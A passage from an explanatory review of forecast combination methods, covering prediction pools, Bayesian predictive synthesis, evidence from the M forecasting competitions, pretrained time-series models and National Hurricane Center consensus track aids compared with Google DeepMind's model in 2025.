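| Mixture with hidden states | −19 | Third-largest weight | 31.3 |
| Stochastic volatility | −143 | Excluded | 0 |
| Exponential GARCH | −232 | Second-largest weight | 19.5 |
| GARCH with normal shocks | −257 | Excluded | 0 |
| Normal with constant volatility | −1,253 | Excluded | 0 |

A lead of 19 corresponds to odds of about 180 million to 1, so Bayesian model averaging would have put almost all the weight on the heavy-tailed GARCH model. The optimal pool also gives that model the largest weight, but removing it worsens the pool less than removing either of the other two members, because those two together can supply most of what it contributes.

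The weights above use the whole sample. When Geweke and Amisano recalculated them each day from past data only, the pool scored about 3 points lower but still beat the best single model by roughly 50 points. This is strong evidence that the pool was better, though it assigned only about 0.7% more density to a typical day's outcome. Durham and Geweke later added intraday returns and option prices, and found that the optimal pool's prediction probabilities were up to 5.29% higher than those of conventional models.

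Equal weights on the three members scored 2 points higher than weights recalculated each day. This comparison unfairly favors equal weights, because a forecaster in 1976 couldn't have known which three members to include. Still, it suggests that choosing the members mattered more than fine-tuning their weights.

*Prediction with Misspecified Models* reports a similar result for seven US economic series. The three models are a DSGE model, built from a theory of how households and firms behave; a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from past values of all of them; and a dynamic factor model, which summarises many series by a few common factors. The table shows mean log densities per quarter, with the optimal weights chosen in hindsight for each period.

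| | 1966–2010 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | −6.187 | −7.360 | −4.760 | −8.915 |
| Vector autoregression | −6.295 | −8.016 | −4.477 | −8.946 |
| Dynamic factor model | −6.107 | −7.117 | −4.809 | −9.065 |
| Optimal pool | −5.801 | −6.818 | −4.388 | −8.650 |
| Equal weights | −5.803 | −6.853 | −4.493 | −8.660 |

From the early 1970s onwards, Bayesian model averaging gave nearly all the weight to the dynamic factor model, even during 1985–2007, when that model was the worst of the three. Over the full period, the equal-weight pool assigned about 35% more probability density per quarter to the actual outcomes than the factor model did.

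Estimated weights beat equal ones on average when the error in estimating them lowers the mean log density by less than equal weighting does. For two models, a weight that misses the optimum by d lowers the mean log density by about ½Jd², where J is the average of ((p₁ − p₂)/pool density)². With T independent past outcomes, the estimated weight has a variance of about 1/(TJ). J cancels, so the expected loss from estimation is about 1/(2T) per forecast, or (N − 1)/(2T) for N models. These large-sample approximations assume that no optimal weight is zero.

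Over the full period, the optimal weights beat equal weights by only 0.002 per quarter. With three models, the loss from estimating the weights would exceed that gain until the forecaster had 500 quarters of data, or 125 years. In 1985–2007 the gain was 0.105, and ten quarters of data would have been enough, but the forecaster would have needed to know in 1985 that the earlier data no longer applied.

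### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Prediction pools use each model's density as given. In an older tradition, which Aastveit and colleagues trace to work by Robert Winkler and Peter Morris from 1968 onwards, a decision maker treats experts' densities as data. These densities can be biased, imprecise or repetitive, so the decision maker needs a model of how they relate to the outcome.

Kenichiro McAlinn and Mike West turned this idea into a method for time series in 2019. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, set out its structure:

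1. Each forecaster j reports a density for the outcome y_t. The decision maker treats it as describing an unknown value x_j,t, the forecaster's signal.
2. A regression links the outcome to the signals: y_t = θ₀,t + θ₁,t x₁,t + … + θ_J,t x_J,t + ν_t, where ν_t is normal noise with variance v_t.
3. The coefficients and the noise variance can drift. Before each period, the method widens its uncertainty about them, so older data gradually lose influence.
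4. To forecast, a computer draws signals from the reported densities and coefficients from their current distribution, calculates y_t and repeats this thousands of times. The results form the combined distribution.
5. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule updates the coefficients, the noise variance and the estimated signals, and the cycle starts again.

The intercept θ₀,t can correct a bias that all the forecasters share, and the coefficients needn't sum to one. The method estimates the coefficients together, so, like regression weights, they can account for two forecasters providing mostly the same information.

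Suppose two forecasters report normal distributions for inflation centred on 2.2% and 2.9%, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Let the intercept be −0.1, both coefficients 0.5 and the noise variance v_t 0.04, all known exactly. The combined distribution is centred on 2.45%, and its variance is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.165, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41. The method draws the signals independently, so v_t has to account for errors the forecasters share. If past misses were larger than independent errors would explain, the method raises v_t.

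This flexibility requires a long record, because 16 forecasters mean 17 coefficients to track. Johnson and colleagues start each forecaster's coefficient very close to 1/16, so the weights begin nearly equal and diverge only as evidence accumulates.

### When forecasters come and go

The original method also needs every forecaster to report in every round, which is rare in surveys. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and many skip rounds or stop reporting for years. If an unusually uncertain forecaster skips a round, the equal-weight pool gets narrower even though nothing has changed in the economy.

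Johnson and colleagues instead keep absent forecasters in the model and infer their signals from those who reported. For example, if two forecasters with equally variable signals each have a coefficient of 0.5 and one drops out, the other's coefficient rises to 0.995 when their signals have a correlation of 0.99, but stays at 0.5 when the correlation is 0. With zero correlation, the intercept now includes the absent forecaster's expected contribution.

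They tested this on year-ahead inflation forecasts from 16 of the most regular participants, using 42 quarters for training and 57 for evaluation. They also tested it on unemployment. The correlation between signals is assumed rather than estimated, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. Each root mean squared error is a ratio to the error with equal weights, so values below 1 are better. The gain is the increase in total log density over equal weights.

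| Assumed correlation | Inflation: error | Inflation: gain | Unemployment: error | Unemployment: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 30.2 | 0.65 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 32.8 | 0.95 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 32.9 | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 32.8 | 0.98 | 6.5 |

The combined distributions beat equal weights throughout. The point forecasts were less robust, since assuming no correlation gave the worst result for inflation but by far the best for unemployment. For inflation, filling gaps with a forecaster's last report did worse than equal weights on both measures.

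Most of the gain for inflation came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and the method did worse than equal weights in the middle of the sample. During the surge it relied much more on the intercept, which suggests it gained largely by correcting an error the forecasters shared, and less by identifying the more accurate forecasters. The test didn't include the original method, which can't handle missing reports, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from handling them.

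### Weights that depend on the outcome

One model may describe ordinary outcomes well and another extreme ones. A pool with constant weights has to compromise, but the weights can also vary with the value of y:

p(y) = w₀h₀(y) + w₁(y)h₁(y) + … + w_K(y)h_K(y)

Here h₁ to h_K are the models' densities, and h₀ is a broad fallback density in case they are all wrong. In 2025 Matthew Johnson and Mike West proposed a version of predictive synthesis in which each model's weight is a bell-shaped curve that peaks where the model is most useful.

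Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, show that these bell curves cannot approximate some sets of weights. The peaks of the curves must sum to one, and no set of them can come close to giving one model full weight below zero and another full weight above it. With enough data, the best-fitting curves may become so wide that they are practically flat, which turns the method back into a linear pool with constant weights. Matano and Irie instead propose softmax weights, which give each model a score that depends on its signal and then convert the scores into weights that sum to one. One model's weight can then rise towards 1 in some regions and fall towards 0 in others.

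They compared the methods on simulated data, with one run per sample size. The table shows mean log densities on new data for a case where both models are biased and each fits better on one side of zero.

| Method | 10 past outcomes | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −2.22 | −2.21 | −2.19 |
| Optimal linear pool | −2.21 | −2.10 | −2.07 |
| Synthesis with bell-shaped weights | −1.99 | −1.90 | −1.83 |
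| Synthesis with softmax weights | −1.96 | −1.87 | −1.82 |

The differences overstate the benefit of outcome-dependent weights, because both synthesis methods also correct the models' biases, which the linear pools don't. With 1,000 outcomes, the bell-shaped weights were nearly constant yet scored almost as well as the softmax weights, so most of the lead over the optimal pool must come from the bias correction. The comparison with the equal-weight pool overstates the benefit further, because that pool gives a third of its weight to the very broad fallback density.

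In a second case, the models needed no bias correction, and one suited the centre of the distribution and the other the tails. With 10 outcomes, the optimal linear pool was the best method, scoring −2.50. With 1,000 outcomes, a more flexible softmax version was best, scoring −2.47 against −2.50. The extra parameters therefore help only when the record is fairly long, and the gain is small. The method also treats outcomes as independent over time, which limits its use for economic series.

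### Following the weights with a particle filter

*Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025) belongs to a separate line of work, in which the weights are positive, sum to one and drift over time. A particle filter tracks the weights using a large number of particles, each of which is one possible set of weights. In every period, the filter moves the particles slightly at random, measures how well each one's combined forecast fits the outcome, and replaces particles that fit poorly with copies of those that fit well.

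One method adds a term that can shift weight towards models whose current forecasts differ most from the others. It uses disagreement as a proxy for low error correlation, but a forecast can also differ because it is wrong. A filter therefore estimates from past outcomes how strongly to reward disagreement.

A test of the filter on monthly oil prices from 1992 to 2024 used five models and 1,000 particles. At one month ahead, equal weights, Bayesian model averaging and the best single model each had a root mean squared error of 2.24. The error was 1.51 for a filter without the disagreement term and 1.34 for the filter with it, which is 40% lower than the error for equal weights.

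A gain of this size is hard to believe. The five models' errors ranged only from 2.24 to 2.37, so the filter would have to predict before each month which model would do well. The printed algorithm updates the weights with a month's price before forecasting that month. If the calculations followed that order, the forecasts were not out of sample. Luo and colleagues also searched for the filter starting values that gave the lowest CRPS. If the search used the test data, it gave the filter another advantage over equal weights.

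## Evidence from economics and forecasting competitions

The first M competition, named after its organiser Spyros Makridakis, tested 24 forecasting methods on up to 1,001 economic, business and demographic time series. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports that participants forecast up to six years ahead for yearly series, eight quarters for quarterly series and 18 months for monthly series. They fitted their models without using the test values.

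Two of the 24 methods combined the same six single methods: five versions of exponential smoothing and an automatic autoregressive method. The simple average of the six was more accurate overall than even the best of them chosen in hindsight. Wang and colleagues say the average outperformed the individual models, but the original claim covers only those six, not the other 16 single methods.

The second combination used optimal weights estimated from the covariances of the six methods' errors. It also did well, but not as well as the simple average. The errors came from the same data used to fit the methods, and weights estimated this way can favour a method that overfits.

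The average rankings of four leading methods over all the series did not differ significantly from that of single exponential smoothing. Three of the four were among the methods being averaged, as was single exponential smoothing. Equal weights lose the least accuracy when the methods being averaged are similarly accurate.

Rankings in the competition also depended on the error measure. Arnold Zellner claimed that a Bayesian method had won because it had the lowest root mean squared error. According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992), Chris Chatfield then showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the rankings on that measure. Squared errors depend on a series' units, so a few series with large numbers can outweigh the rest. Most later competitions therefore used percentage errors or other measures without units.

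Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tried five ways of estimating weights, two of which beat both the individual methods and the simple average. Clemen draws the lesson that it is usually better to ignore correlations when calculating weights. But the two successful procedures stood out only after the test, so a forecaster choosing among the five beforehand might have done worse.

The next competition, M2, showed that combining can produce a large gain when the individual forecasts are poor. It covered 23 monthly series, with forecasts up to 14 months ahead. Five experts' mean absolute percentage error averaged 16.5%, and combining their forecasts reduced it to 13.4%. For three exponential smoothing methods, the error averaged 12.2%, and combining reduced it to 11.7%. The experts gained far more from combining, but their combined forecast was still less accurate than the smoothing methods were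 on average.

### What Armstrong's 12.5% measures

In a 1989 review, Clemen listed more than 200 publications and called their results "virtually unanimous" in finding that combining forecasts increases accuracy. Clemen describes the review as a catalogue, not a critical assessment, and it doesn't calculate an average gain or compare the studies against a common benchmark. In one exception from its bibliography, Ahlers and Lakonishok found that averages of economists' forecasts for ten variables did not improve on simple models.

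In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong (2001) found that equal-weight combinations reduced errors by an average of 12.5% across 30 comparisons, with a range from 3% to 24%. Armstrong measured these reductions against the average error of the individual forecasts, which is the easiest of the three benchmarks to beat.

Armstrong notes that combining forecasts reduced error in all 30 comparisons. In 28 of them, this was mathematically certain because a simple average can't do worse than its average member on absolute, percentage or squared error, so only the size of the reduction is informative. The other two comparisons counted wrong predictions, for which there is no such guarantee.

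Some of the studies also report each member's error, so we can compare the combination with the member that turned out to be most accurate. The errors below are mean absolute errors in per cent.

| Forecasts | Average member | Best member | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capital spending, 1949–1954, two surveys | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| US housing starts, 1951–1956, two surveys | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
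| US plant and equipment spending, 1970–1980, three surveys | 2.55 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| UK economy, 1961, econometric model and extrapolation | 5.65 | 5.05 | 5.08 |
| Attendance at arts events, 1977–1978, econometric model and managers | 33.0 | 31.2 | 28.9 |

The combination beat the best member in three of the five cases, but each test had only 6 to 20 forecasts. The largest reduction in error against the average member was 20%, for plant and equipment spending, but that combination was slightly less accurate than the best of its three surveys. A forecaster might well have chosen that survey beforehand, because it covered 13,000 firms while the other two each covered fewer than 1,000.

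In larger studies, combinations have done better against their best component. Lobo combined analysts' forecasts of the earnings of 205 firms with a statistical extrapolation. The combinations had lower errors than their best component at every horizon from one to four quarters ahead. Blattberg and Hoch averaged a buyer's forecasts with those of an econometric model at five companies, and the average beat the better of the two at all five.

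Armstrong's review includes one direct comparison between combining forecasts and selecting a single model. Meade and Islam applied seven models of how technologies spread to 47 data sets. The combined forecast was more accurate out of sample than the best-fitting model in 77% of cases. Selecting by fit is a weak rule, though, because a flexible model can fit the past well but forecast badly.

Past forecasting accuracy didn't always predict later accuracy. Among 12 US econometric services, those that ranked higher for accuracy in 1971 tended to rank lower in 1972. Among five models of the UK economy from 1962 to 1967, those that forecast best in one year didn't tend to do so in the next. But when Makridakis tested four leading methods on 111 series from the M competition, the methods that had forecast better in earlier tests were also more accurate later. Choosing a single model by past accuracy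 may therefore work better for statistical methods applied to many series than for economists' models of one economy.

The 12.5% is a rough figure. The 30 comparisons come from 25 studies and mix measures that aren't comparable. For example, Batchelor and Dua's 16.4% reduction is in mean squared error, equivalent to only 8.6% in root mean squared error. For housing starts, the errors in the table imply a reduction of 19%, but Armstrong's list gives 7%. The largest entry, 24.2% from the M competition, is for forecasts 18 months ahead, although Armstrong's stated rule was to average over horizons. In that competition, combining two methods cut the error by 10.1% at 18 months but by only 4.1% at nine months.

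Armstrong concludes from such results that combining should help more at long horizons and when forecasts disagree. Lobo's data support this only when the reduction in error is measured in percentage points. For the third of the forecasts on which analysts disagreed most, combining lowered the error from 66.0% to 57.6%, a relative reduction of 13%. For the third on which they agreed most, it lowered the error from 14.7% to 12.6%, a relative reduction of 14%. The relative reduction was 15% for forecasts one quarter ahead and 12% for forecasts four quarters ahead.

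### What the gains imply about error correlation

Batchelor and Dua's study can be used to check the formula for equally good, equally correlated models. It covered forecasts of output, inflation, profits and unemployment made 6, 12 and 18 months ahead by 22 economists in the Blue Chip survey. Averaging two economists' forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 9.2%, and averaging ten reduced it by 16.4%.

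According to the formula, averaging N forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ reduces the error variance by a fraction (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/N). The 9.2% reduction for two economists implies ρ = 1 − 0.092/0.5, and the 16.4% reduction for ten implies ρ = 1 − 0.164/0.9, both about 0.82. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of an unlimited number of such economists would reduce the error variance by only about 18%.

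Batchelor and Dua reduced error more when they combined economists who used different methods or, especially, different economic assumptions. Lobo and Nair found the same for forecasts of 96 firms' earnings. Combining two sets of analysts' forecasts reduced the mean absolute percentage error by 0.6% relative to the average error of the individual forecasts, combining two extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and combining one of each reduced it by 5.2%.

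In some of these studies, unequal weights produced smaller errors than equal weights. In another study of company earnings, Lobo estimated weights by regression on past results and got an average error of 52.8%, compared with 56% for equal weights. For river runoff in 11 areas, equal weights reduced the error by 9.4%, and weights based on past accuracy reduced it by 14.6% on average.

### Output growth and the European Central Bank's survey

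Stock and Watson's combinations of output-growth forecasts often beat an autoregression, a single model fixed in advance. The autoregression is a harder benchmark than the average member of the combinations because it outperformed that average member. The result doesn't show whether the combinations also beat the individual predictor that was best in hindsight, but that predictor would have been hard to identify in advance, since a predictor's good performance in one period seemed unrelated to whether it was useful in a later one.

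*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tests whether other ways of combining the forecasts in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters can beat their simple average. The alternatives include trimmed means, weights based on past performance, regression weights and weights shrunk towards equality. The forecasts are for euro-area output growth, unemployment and inflation one and two years ahead.

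Only a few of these schemes beat the simple average for output growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. Genre and colleagues then applied White's reality check, a test of whether the best of many schemes could have done so well by luck. After this correction, they cautioned against assuming that the improvements would last. Because the benchmark was the simple average, the study compares ways of combining forecasts and gives no evidence on whether to combine them. Elliott and Liao similarly found that equal and estimated weights performed almost equally well in the US survey.

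Combining can also matter less than the quality of the models. Attolico tested estimates of Singapore's current economic growth on 26 quarters, from 2017 to mid-2023. Penalised regressions, neural networks and models that condense many indicators into a few typically cut errors by 40–60% compared with standard benchmarks such as a random walk. The formal accuracy tests compared combinations of the strongest models with the same benchmarks, not with the best single machine-learning model, so they don't show how much combining contributed.

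### M4

Hibon and Evgeniou showed that the best combinations in the M3 competition were about as accurate as the best single methods. M4, in 2018, was far larger, with 100,000 series and horizons from six years for yearly data to 48 hours for hourly data. In *The M4 Competition* (2020), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models.

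The table shows the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. The official ranking also used a second measure.

| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Holt's exponential smoothing | 13.78 |
| Single exponential smoothing | 13.09 |
| Damped exponential smoothing | 12.66 |
| Simple average of these three | 12.56 |
| Theta method | 12.31 |
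| Median of four statistical models (sixth place) | 11.89 |
| Weights learned across series (second place) | 11.72 |
| Hybrid of smoothing and neural network (first place) | 11.37 |

The organisers used the simple average of the three smoothing methods as their benchmark. The benchmark was 4.7% more accurate than its average member but only 0.8% more accurate than its best member. The Theta method, a single method that was not one of the three, beat the benchmark by 2%.

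Slawek Smyl's winning entry was 9.4% more accurate than the benchmark. It used exponential smoothing to track each series' level and seasonal pattern, and a neural network trained on many series to predict the rest. Smyl fitted the two parts together as one model rather than averaging separate smoothing and neural forecasts. But the final entry also averaged the output of several such networks, so its success supports both building better models and combining forecasts, and the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed.

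The runner-up, by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, combined nine methods using weights that depended on the series. They described each series by 42 features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. They withheld the end of each series, measured how well each method forecast that part, and trained a set of decision trees to turn the features into weights.

The trees could learn from thousands of series at once, which reduces the estimation problem that makes equal weights hard to beat. Training minimised the weighted average of the methods' individual errors, not the error of the combined forecast. The weights therefore reflect how likely each method is to do well on a series and ignore the correlations between methods.

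Simple combinations performed nearly as well as the leading methods. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination ranked third for yearly series, and that a median of four simple models, by Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov, ranked sixth overall for point forecasts. The median required no estimated weights, and its error was only 1.4% higher than the runner-up's.

### M5 and M6

Entrants in the M5 competition, held in 2020, forecast daily unit sales at ten Walmart stores over 28 days. They forecast 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores, plus totals at higher levels. YeonJun In won the competition for point forecasts by averaging models trained with LightGBM, a program that builds forecasts from many small decision trees. Each of the 220 models covered a whole store, a product category within a store or a single department within a store. Each store, category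 and department had two versions of its model, one of which used its own forecasts for earlier days to predict later ones. The forecast for each product was the simple average of the forecasts from the six models that applied to it.

The winning entry's error was about 22% lower than that of exponential smoothing, the organisers' best benchmark. Exponential smoothing is a conventional model and wasn't among those the entry combined, so most of the gain may have come from using decision trees and the information they drew on, rather than from combining them. The comparison doesn't show how the winner's best single set of models would have done.

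The M6 competition ran from 2022 to 2023 and covered 100 shares and exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, participants chose a portfolio and forecast the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100. Most teams' forecasts were worse than giving every fifth a probability of 20%.

Filip Staněk, who won the prize for forecasting and investment together, came fourth in forecasting. He trained one neural network to produce forecasting models for related assets. This method shares data across series rather than averaging different models' forecasts. Averages of the top teams' forecasts beat the best team, but apparently only when the teams were chosen with hindsight.

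### Pretrained time-series models

Until recently, forecasters fitted a model to the series they wanted to forecast, or to a group of similar ones. A pretrained time-series model is a large neural network already trained on a huge collection of series from many fields. It can forecast a new series without further fitting. Examples include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

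*fev-bench* (Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 100 forecasting tasks. Each of the leading pretrained models was more accurate on its own than a combination of classical statistical methods. This shows that averaging weak forecasts may not make up for the lack of a strong one. It doesn't count against combining in general, because the combination didn't include the pretrained models.

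Combinations of pretrained models have also done well. *TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) describes software that combines several of them. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy for probability forecasts on GIFT-Eval, a Salesforce benchmark with 23 data sets and more than 144,000 series. The comparison for such a result is the best single model on the leaderboard, which is chosen in hindsight. But anyone who picks an ensemble's members from a public leaderboard also benefits from hindsight, because the members' test scores are already known.

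Pretrained forecasting models may have seen the test data, because public collections of time series are limited and developers train on many of the same ones that benchmarks use. If a model trained on a test series, its score partly reflects memorization. GIFT-Eval comes with a separate training collection that excludes the test data, and its leaderboard marks models whose training data overlapped with the test data.

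Removing the test series from the training data may not remove all the information about them. *Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can also learn about shocks that affect many series at once. A model trained on one country's electricity demand during the pandemic has some information about demand in neighbouring countries in the same months, even if the training data didn't include those countries.

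Leakage of test data into a model's training can distort the comparison in either direction. It improves that model's score, which makes the model harder for a combination of unaffected models to beat. A combination that includes the affected model also gains from the leak. Only forecasts issued before the outcomes exist, as the M6 competition required, rule out both problems.

### Publication bias and uneven comparisons

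Journals may be more willing to publish a new combination method that beats its benchmark than one that doesn't. Such a bias can exaggerate the gain over the average member but not reverse its sign, because a simple average can't do worse than its average member. A combination can do worse than a selected model or the best model in hindsight, so missing studies could change the conclusion of those comparisons. Armstrong asked researchers for omitted studies and had 16 authors check the summaries of their work, but this could not recover results nobody had written up.

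Competitions are less exposed to this bias because the organisers fix the data and scoring measures beforehand and publish the losing entries. In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, but that favours combining only if combinations made up a smaller share of all the entries.

Researchers often test many combination schemes against one or two single models and highlight the best scheme. Suppose ten schemes are all exactly as accurate as a single-model benchmark, and a researcher tests each for an improvement at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one scheme appeared significantly better. Schemes that use the same forecasts tend to succeed and fail together, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. The reality check that Genre and colleagues used corrects for this, provided the researcher includes every scheme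 they tried.

The imbalance can also favour single models. Comparing one simple average with the most accurate of 22 economists gives the individuals 22 chances to be lucky and the combination only one. A fair test selects both a single model and a combination using only past data, then compares their accuracy on new outcomes. The comparisons by Meade and Islam and by Hibon and Evgeniou came close to this, and the combinations were more accurate in both.

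## Evidence from weather and hurricane forecasts

Weather centres issue their forecasts before the weather occurs, so their real-time records are free of the leaked test data that can distort benchmarks. The records also grow quickly, because a centre may forecast the same storm every six hours. Records of seasonal forecasts grow more slowly and include only a few decades of past cases. Much of the early research on combining weather models used seasonal forecasts.

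### Why several models can beat the best one

Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, compared single-system ensembles from several European centres with a multi-model ensemble that pooled their runs. The multi-model ensemble was generally more skilful. Part of the gain came from errors cancelling, but they attributed most of it to more reliable probabilities.

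A pool containing weaker models can beat the best single model. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) studied this in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?* They used a toy model that generates artificial outcomes and ensembles, so they could set each ensemble's skill and overconfidence. In the toy model, all the runs in an overconfident ensemble are shifted by the same error, which their spread doesn't reflect.

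In a simpler example that works the same way, suppose the outcome is a predictable part plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each of two models predicts the predictable part with an independent error, also with a variance of 1, but its ensemble represents only the noise. Each model's stated variance is therefore 1, while its actual error variance is 2.

| Forecast | Actual error variance | Stated variance | Expected CRPS |
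|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| One model, widened to match its error | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Equal-weight linear pool of both models | 1.5 | 1.5 on average | 0.70 |

Pooling the models reduces the error and widens the distribution. Widening one model's distribution corrects only its overconfidence and improves the forecast much less. Weigel and colleagues also found that inflating an ensemble did not match the improvement from combining models.

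Adding a poor model to a mixture can improve the forecast. If the second model's error in the predictable part had a variance of 3, its CRPS would be 1.22, far worse than the first model's 0.82, but an equal mixture of the two would score 0.81.

A linear pool of calibrated forecasts can beat the best of them when each forecaster knows something different, as in Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation. Weigel and colleagues concluded that a multi-model ensemble can beat its best member only if the members are overconfident, but this does not hold in general. In their toy model, calibrated ensembles have no separate errors for averaging to cancel.

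### When the single model has a long record

The apparent advantage of combining may also depend on how well forecasters have fitted the single model. In *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, Higgins, Du and Smith (2018) tested this on a simple, chaotic equation for the size of an animal population. They built four imperfect models of the equation and ran each nine times from slightly different starting values.

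To turn nine runs into a distribution, they placed a normal curve around each run and mixed the result with the long-run distribution of outcomes. They estimated the width of the curves and the proportions of the mixture, then the weights on the four models. They did this with 2,048 past cases and again with 40, which is closer to the number seasonal forecasters have. They repeated each exercise on 512 sets of past cases.

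With only 40 cases, the single models typically scored between half a bit and two bits worse than with 2,048. A score one bit worse means that the forecast assigned half as much probability density to the outcome. The model weights also varied widely, and models with useful information often got a weight of zero. The combination was still usually better than the best single model when both had the same amount of data.

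| Cases used for the combination | Cases used for the single model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | Combination usually better |
| 40 | 40 | Combination usually better, with a larger advantage when the best model was hard to identify |
| 40 | 2,048 | Smaller advantage, and the single model sometimes won, especially at longer lead times |

The last comparison favours the single model, because the combination had far less data. It shows that combining helps partly because it protects against a badly fitted or badly chosen model. A long record provides some of the same protection.

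The combination also had 36 runs, while each single model had nine. Higgins and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would use the best model with an equally large ensemble. They expect that it might well outperform the combination, but they didn't test this. They also caution that results from such a simple system may not carry over to the atmosphere.

### How hurricane forecasters combine models

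The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position and maximum wind speed of every tropical storm in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult many models and several "consensus aids", which combine forecasts. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares these forecasts with the storms' actual positions and wind speeds.

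The simplest aid for storm tracks is TVCA, which averages the positions forecast by the available models with equal weights. Its eastern Pacific version is TVCE. HCCA, the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program Corrected Consensus Approach, weights its members by past performance and tries to correct their biases. This requires more estimation than TVCA, but it allows HCCA to give less weight to a weak member.

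The track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km). NHC also reports skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is below that of a baseline using only climatology and the storm's recent motion:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the consensus aids TVCA and HCCA were among the most accurate track aids. The best individual model in that comparison was EMXI, from the European centre ECMWF, and its skill was about 5% lower at most lead times. If this means five percentage points, the difference in track error would be about 15 nautical miles for a three-day forecast, using the 2025 baseline error.

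EMXI is the best model in hindsight, but a forecaster choosing beforehand might have done worse, because the best model changes. NOAA, NHC's parent agency, notes that the best track model often varies from season to season, partly because developers change the models. In the eastern Pacific over the same three years, it also varied with lead time. EMXI was the best individual model up to 60 hours, but models from the US Global Forecast System (GFS) did better at some longer lead times.

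### Google DeepMind's first season

GDMI, Google DeepMind's model, changed this ranking in 2025. The next table shows that season's mean track errors in nautical miles. The last column shows the error of the best other individual model for each row, chosen in hindsight.

| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | GDMI | HCCA | TVCA or TVCE | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 170 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 37.8 |
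| Atlantic, 72 hours | 103 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 100.4 |
| Atlantic, 96 hours | 78 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 126.2 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 59 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 157 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 87 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 hours | 66 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 49 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 128.3 | 136.1 |

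Without GDMI, combining would have done well again in 2025. HCCA beat every individual model other than GDMI at every lead time in both basins. The simple average also beat them at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, but in the Atlantic EMXI beat it at 12, 96 and 120 hours.

GDMI then beat the combinations, often by a wide margin. Its three-day error in the Atlantic was 24% lower than HCCA's, 33% lower than TVCA's, and 18% lower than that of NHC's official forecast, which human forecasters make after weighing all the guidance.

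HCCA had the lower error only at the shortest lead times in the eastern Pacific and at five days in the Atlantic. The five-day result is weak evidence because it rests on 59 forecasts. NHC issues a forecast every six hours, so these cover about 15 days of storms, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to miss in the same direction.

For wind speed, the combinations did relatively better. The errors below are in knots, and IVCN is the simple average for intensity.

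| Basin and lead time | GDMI | HCCA | IVCN | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Atlantic, 72 hours | 14.6 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 16.2 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 21.9 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 8.6 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 12.9 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 16.7 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 12.0 |

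In the eastern Pacific, HCCA beat GDMI at every lead time. In the Atlantic, GDMI beat HCCA from 36 to 96 hours. At five days, a different regional hurricane model in each basin beat both.

### Was the comparison fair?

The aids apparently didn't include GDMI in 2025. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a research institute at Colorado State University that works with NHC, reports that GDMI's performance that year led to work on adding it to the simple averages and HCCA. The 2025 results therefore compare one strong model with combinations of other models, and don't show whether a combination that included GDMI would have beaten it.

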